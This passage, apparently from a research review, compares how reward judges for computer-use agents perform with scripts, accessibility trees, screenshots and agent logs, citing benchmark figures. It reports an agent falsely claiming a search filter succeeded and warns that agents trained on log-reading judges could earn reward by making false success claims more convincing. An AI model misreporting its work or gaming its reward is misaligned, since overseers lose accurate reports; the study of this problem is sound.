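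FLORA also assumes that progress never has to go backwards. When a peg jams, the robot has to pull it partway out before trying another angle, and the shaping term penalises that movement. Tasks whose steps can be done in several orders are also a problem. If every demonstration attaches the four legs of a table in the same order, the learned program can give too little reward for using a different order.

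## Should computer-use agents be judged from screenshots or structured text?

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software by clicking, typing or running commands. Training one by reinforcement learning requires a reward for each attempt, usually 1 if the agent did the task and 0 if it didn't. A reward program for a robot needs a vision model to locate objects. But software already stores much of the equivalent information as text, such as button labels, file names and order records, so a reward program can use that text instead of a screenshot.

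### Scripts, accessibility trees and screenshots

The most direct method is a script that checks the application's state. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) gives file existence, browser status and system settings as examples. WebArena, a popular set of practice websites, has 812 tasks. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that each task has a handwritten test, which may compare one element of a page with a reference value. Such a script computes a reward from hand-designed features, which someone has to choose again for every task.

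An accessibility tree is a text outline of the interface, which the operating system or browser generates for screen readers and other assistive tools. On macOS it gives each element's role, name, value, state and place in the hierarchy, according to *Tactile* (2026). An entry might describe a ticked checkbox named "Remember me". Nobody chose these features with rewards in mind, but they depend on names written by the application's developers, who often omit them. In one collection of interfaces, *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) found no description for about 43% of the elements that needed one, and for 73% of input controls. Some of the unlabelled elements may be decorative, so the real gap could be smaller.

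A screenshot requires the fewest decisions about content. People still choose the resolution and which moments of the attempt to include.

A script produces a verdict by itself, but a tree or screenshot needs a judge, usually a language model or vision-language model that also receives the instruction. Most judges get a log of the agent's actions and written reasoning as well.

### The same judge with different inputs

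Few studies have given the same judge different inputs. In 2024, Pan and colleagues compared text with images, but the text was a model's description of the final screenshot, not an accessibility tree. The describing model wasn't given the task instruction, because when it was, it tended to invent details that the task called for but the screen didn't show. GPT-4 judged each attempt from the description, and its verdicts agreed with WebArena's scripts 82.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for GPT-4V, which received the screenshot itself. On Android tasks, where people supplied the correct verdicts, agreement was 89.8% for GPT-4 with descriptions and 90.6% for GPT-4V. These gaps are small, and the two methods used different judges.

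*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison. It contains 1,302 attempts at web tasks by agents built on four models. Six experts in web agents labelled the attempts from the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could consult the website and the accessibility tree when the screenshots weren't enough. They settled disagreements by discussion. Each judge then received the agent's log and either the accessibility tree or the screenshot of the final page.

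Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, and recall is the share of successes that the judge accepted. Low precision means the agent is rewarded for failures, while low recall means many of its successes go unrewarded.

| Judge | Precision, tree | Precision, screenshot | Recall, tree | Recall, screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 68.1% | 83.1% | 80.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 69.4% | 81.6% | 76.3% |
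| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 64.5% | 89.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 64.5% | 86.1% | 78.3% |

All four judges recognised more of the successes with the tree, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Precision hardly depended on the input, except for GPT-4o mini, which did better with the screenshot. Even on a set of tasks designed to need visual reasoning, three of the four judges had slightly higher precision with the tree. When GPT-4o mini received both inputs, its precision was 62.1% and its recall 81.7%, both between its results with each one alone. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted it.

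The experts' labels are not reliable enough to settle differences of a point or two. A second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of a subset. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), another expert rechecked 30 of the better-looking attempts and counted eight as failures that were originally labeled successes. In one of the eight, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it picked a mattress advertisement with a phone screenshot.

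The second direct comparison, *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has no clear winner either. It tested judges on 104 attempts at office tasks, using labels that scripts produced and people checked by hand. For presentations, the tree alone did about as well as the tree and screenshot together. The screenshot was best for text documents, and the combination was best for spreadsheets. Only 24 of the attempts involved text documents, so one changed verdict moves accuracy there by four points.

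There is much more evidence on which input helps an agent act, but it doesn't apply to judging. *EntWorld* (2026) found that agents using business software did best with both the tree and the screenshot, and worst with the screenshot alone. However, the tree's lowest-level entries alone could take up tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), and the tree was often incomplete in older applications. *OS-Omni* (2026), which tests how well agents act, therefore lets researchers choose between the tree, the screenshot and both.

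In an example from *A11y-Compressor* (2026), a privacy notice covered a flight-booking page. An agent with only a screenshot recognised the notice but clicked in the wrong place, while an agent with only an accessibility tree tried to use the buttons behind it. A judge doesn't have to click, so only the second kind of mistake could affect it. For example, a judge with only the tree might not notice that a dialog asking whether to save a file is still open at the end.

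### The agent's own account

Lù and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini only the agent's log, without the tree or the screenshot. Precision was still 60.7% and recall 73.9%. Adding the tree raised precision by less than one percentage point and recall by 12 percentage points, so most of the judge's apparent ability came from reading what the agent had written and done.

Newer judges rely on the log too. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of 1,019 attempts on the web, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people independently labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges normally received the log and the last five screenshots. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 91.1% of the successes and rejected 88.9% of the failures, which implies a precision of about 86%.

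Sun and colleagues then changed the inputs. Using three screenshots instead of five changed average accuracy by less than half a point, and using anywhere from one to 16 made little difference. Removing the log lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. For comparison, rerunning the same judge on the same input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6 to 9% of verdicts. Removing the agent's reasoning but keeping its actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points.

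The log contains real evidence, such as the text an agent typed into a form several pages earlier, but also the agent's claims of success, which can be false. In an example from Lù and colleagues, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In two-thirds of the errors that Sun and colleagues counted, the judge accepted an unfinished task as complete. On 284 hard cases, many of which had also divided the human annotators, the best judge was right 69.7% of the time. Since 70% of those attempts were failures, a judge that rejected every attempt would have scored as well.

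An agent's claim of success is a shortcut like the score display in *Seaquest*, except that the agent writes the claim itself. An agent trained on a judge that reads these claims could therefore earn more reward by making them more convincing. Sun and colleagues recommend keeping the full log because it improves accuracy, but their evidence comes from recorded attempts by agents that had not trained against these judges.

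Training the judge can reduce the problem without changing its inputs. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on nearly 100,000 examples in which several strong judges had agreed on the verdict, then trained it further on false successes. The share of failures it rejected rose from 59.9% to 86.0%, and from 14.1% to 57.6% on the hard cases, but the share of real successes it accepted fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. They estimate that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with their model.

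### What each input gets wrong

Scripts made the fewest false acceptances in the study by Lù and colleagues, with a precision of 83.8%, but their recall was only 55.9%. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the script rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name. Such errors can rank agents in the wrong order. On WebArena, the experts judged 42.3% of the GPT-4o agent's attempts and 33.3% of the Qwen2.5-VL agent's successful, while the scripts gave 25.6% and 29.5%.

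A judge without a screenshot can miss how a page is arranged. In one case, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column, but the agent opened the second product in the first row. The agent stated in its reasoning that this was the right one, and the judge agreed. *Tactile* points out that trees can also be stale or misleading. If a shopping site removed an item from the basket without updating the tree, a judge that read the tree would conclude the item was still there.

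*CUARewardBench* (2025) shows what goes wrong with screenshots. It contains 272 attempts at desktop tasks, 139 of them successful. People labelled them by checking whether the final state matched the instruction and whether the agent had caused harmful side effects. All the judges used screenshots, so the benchmark can't compare inputs, but the researchers sorted 53 errors of the best judge, GLM-4.5V, by cause:

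| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning from correct observations | 19 |
| Misreading the screen | 16 |
| Misunderstanding the agent's actions | 9 |
| Not knowing how the software works | 8 |
| Information that never appeared on screen | 1 |

In one case of misreading, the judge didn't notice that the agent had missed the last few characters of a line it was supposed to strike through. A tree or a script that reads the document's formatting could catch this. The one case of missing information was a task to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes in GIMP, an image editor. The agent succeeded, but no screenshot showed the file size, which a script could check in one line.

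Just over half of the errors came from faulty reasoning or missing knowledge about the software, and a different input might not fix these. For example, an agent that had to enlarge the text magnified the whole screen instead. Ubuntu has a separate setting for text size, but the judge lacked this knowledge, so it accepted the result.

The wording of the judge's prompt also made more difference than the choice between tree and screenshot did in the other study. GLM-4.5V had a precision of 76.8% and a recall of 92.8% with one prompt, and 82.9% and 77.0% with a stricter one. Accepting a verdict only when all three verdicts from two models and two prompts agreed raised precision to 89.8%, but left about a third of the attempts without a verdict.

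### Judges that inspect the application

A recorded attempt shows only part of the application's state, whichever format the judge reads. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes newer judges that investigate the software directly after the agent has finished. Shi and colleagues measured the benefit by restoring the final state of each office task and letting the judge use tools on it. For GPT-5 mini, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 45 to 76 on presentations, from 48 to 72 on text documents and from 64 to 82 on spreadsheets. These gains are far larger than the differences between tree and screenshot that Lù and colleagues found, although the judges and tasks were different. Judges with access to the state still made errors, and when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge, 60 to 67% of its remaining errors on these tasks came from misinterpreting what the tools returned.

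*VeriCUA* (2026) gives examples in which such checks corrected other judges. Two other judges accepted an attempt to record one video, but the phone's stored media showed that the agent had recorded three clips. In another case, both judges rejected a successful attempt to queue media in a particular order, and only the player's database could confirm that the order was right. These cases were selected by the method's developers, so they don't show how often the checks help.

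A judge that has only a recording can't query the application, and the most useful evidence varies by task. In one *VeriCUA* example, the final screen showed cheap shoes, but the accessibility tree listed others above the price limit and showed that the agent was on a search page instead of the category page. In another, every judge had accepted a finished export, but an earlier preview image showed the text at the top instead of in the centre.
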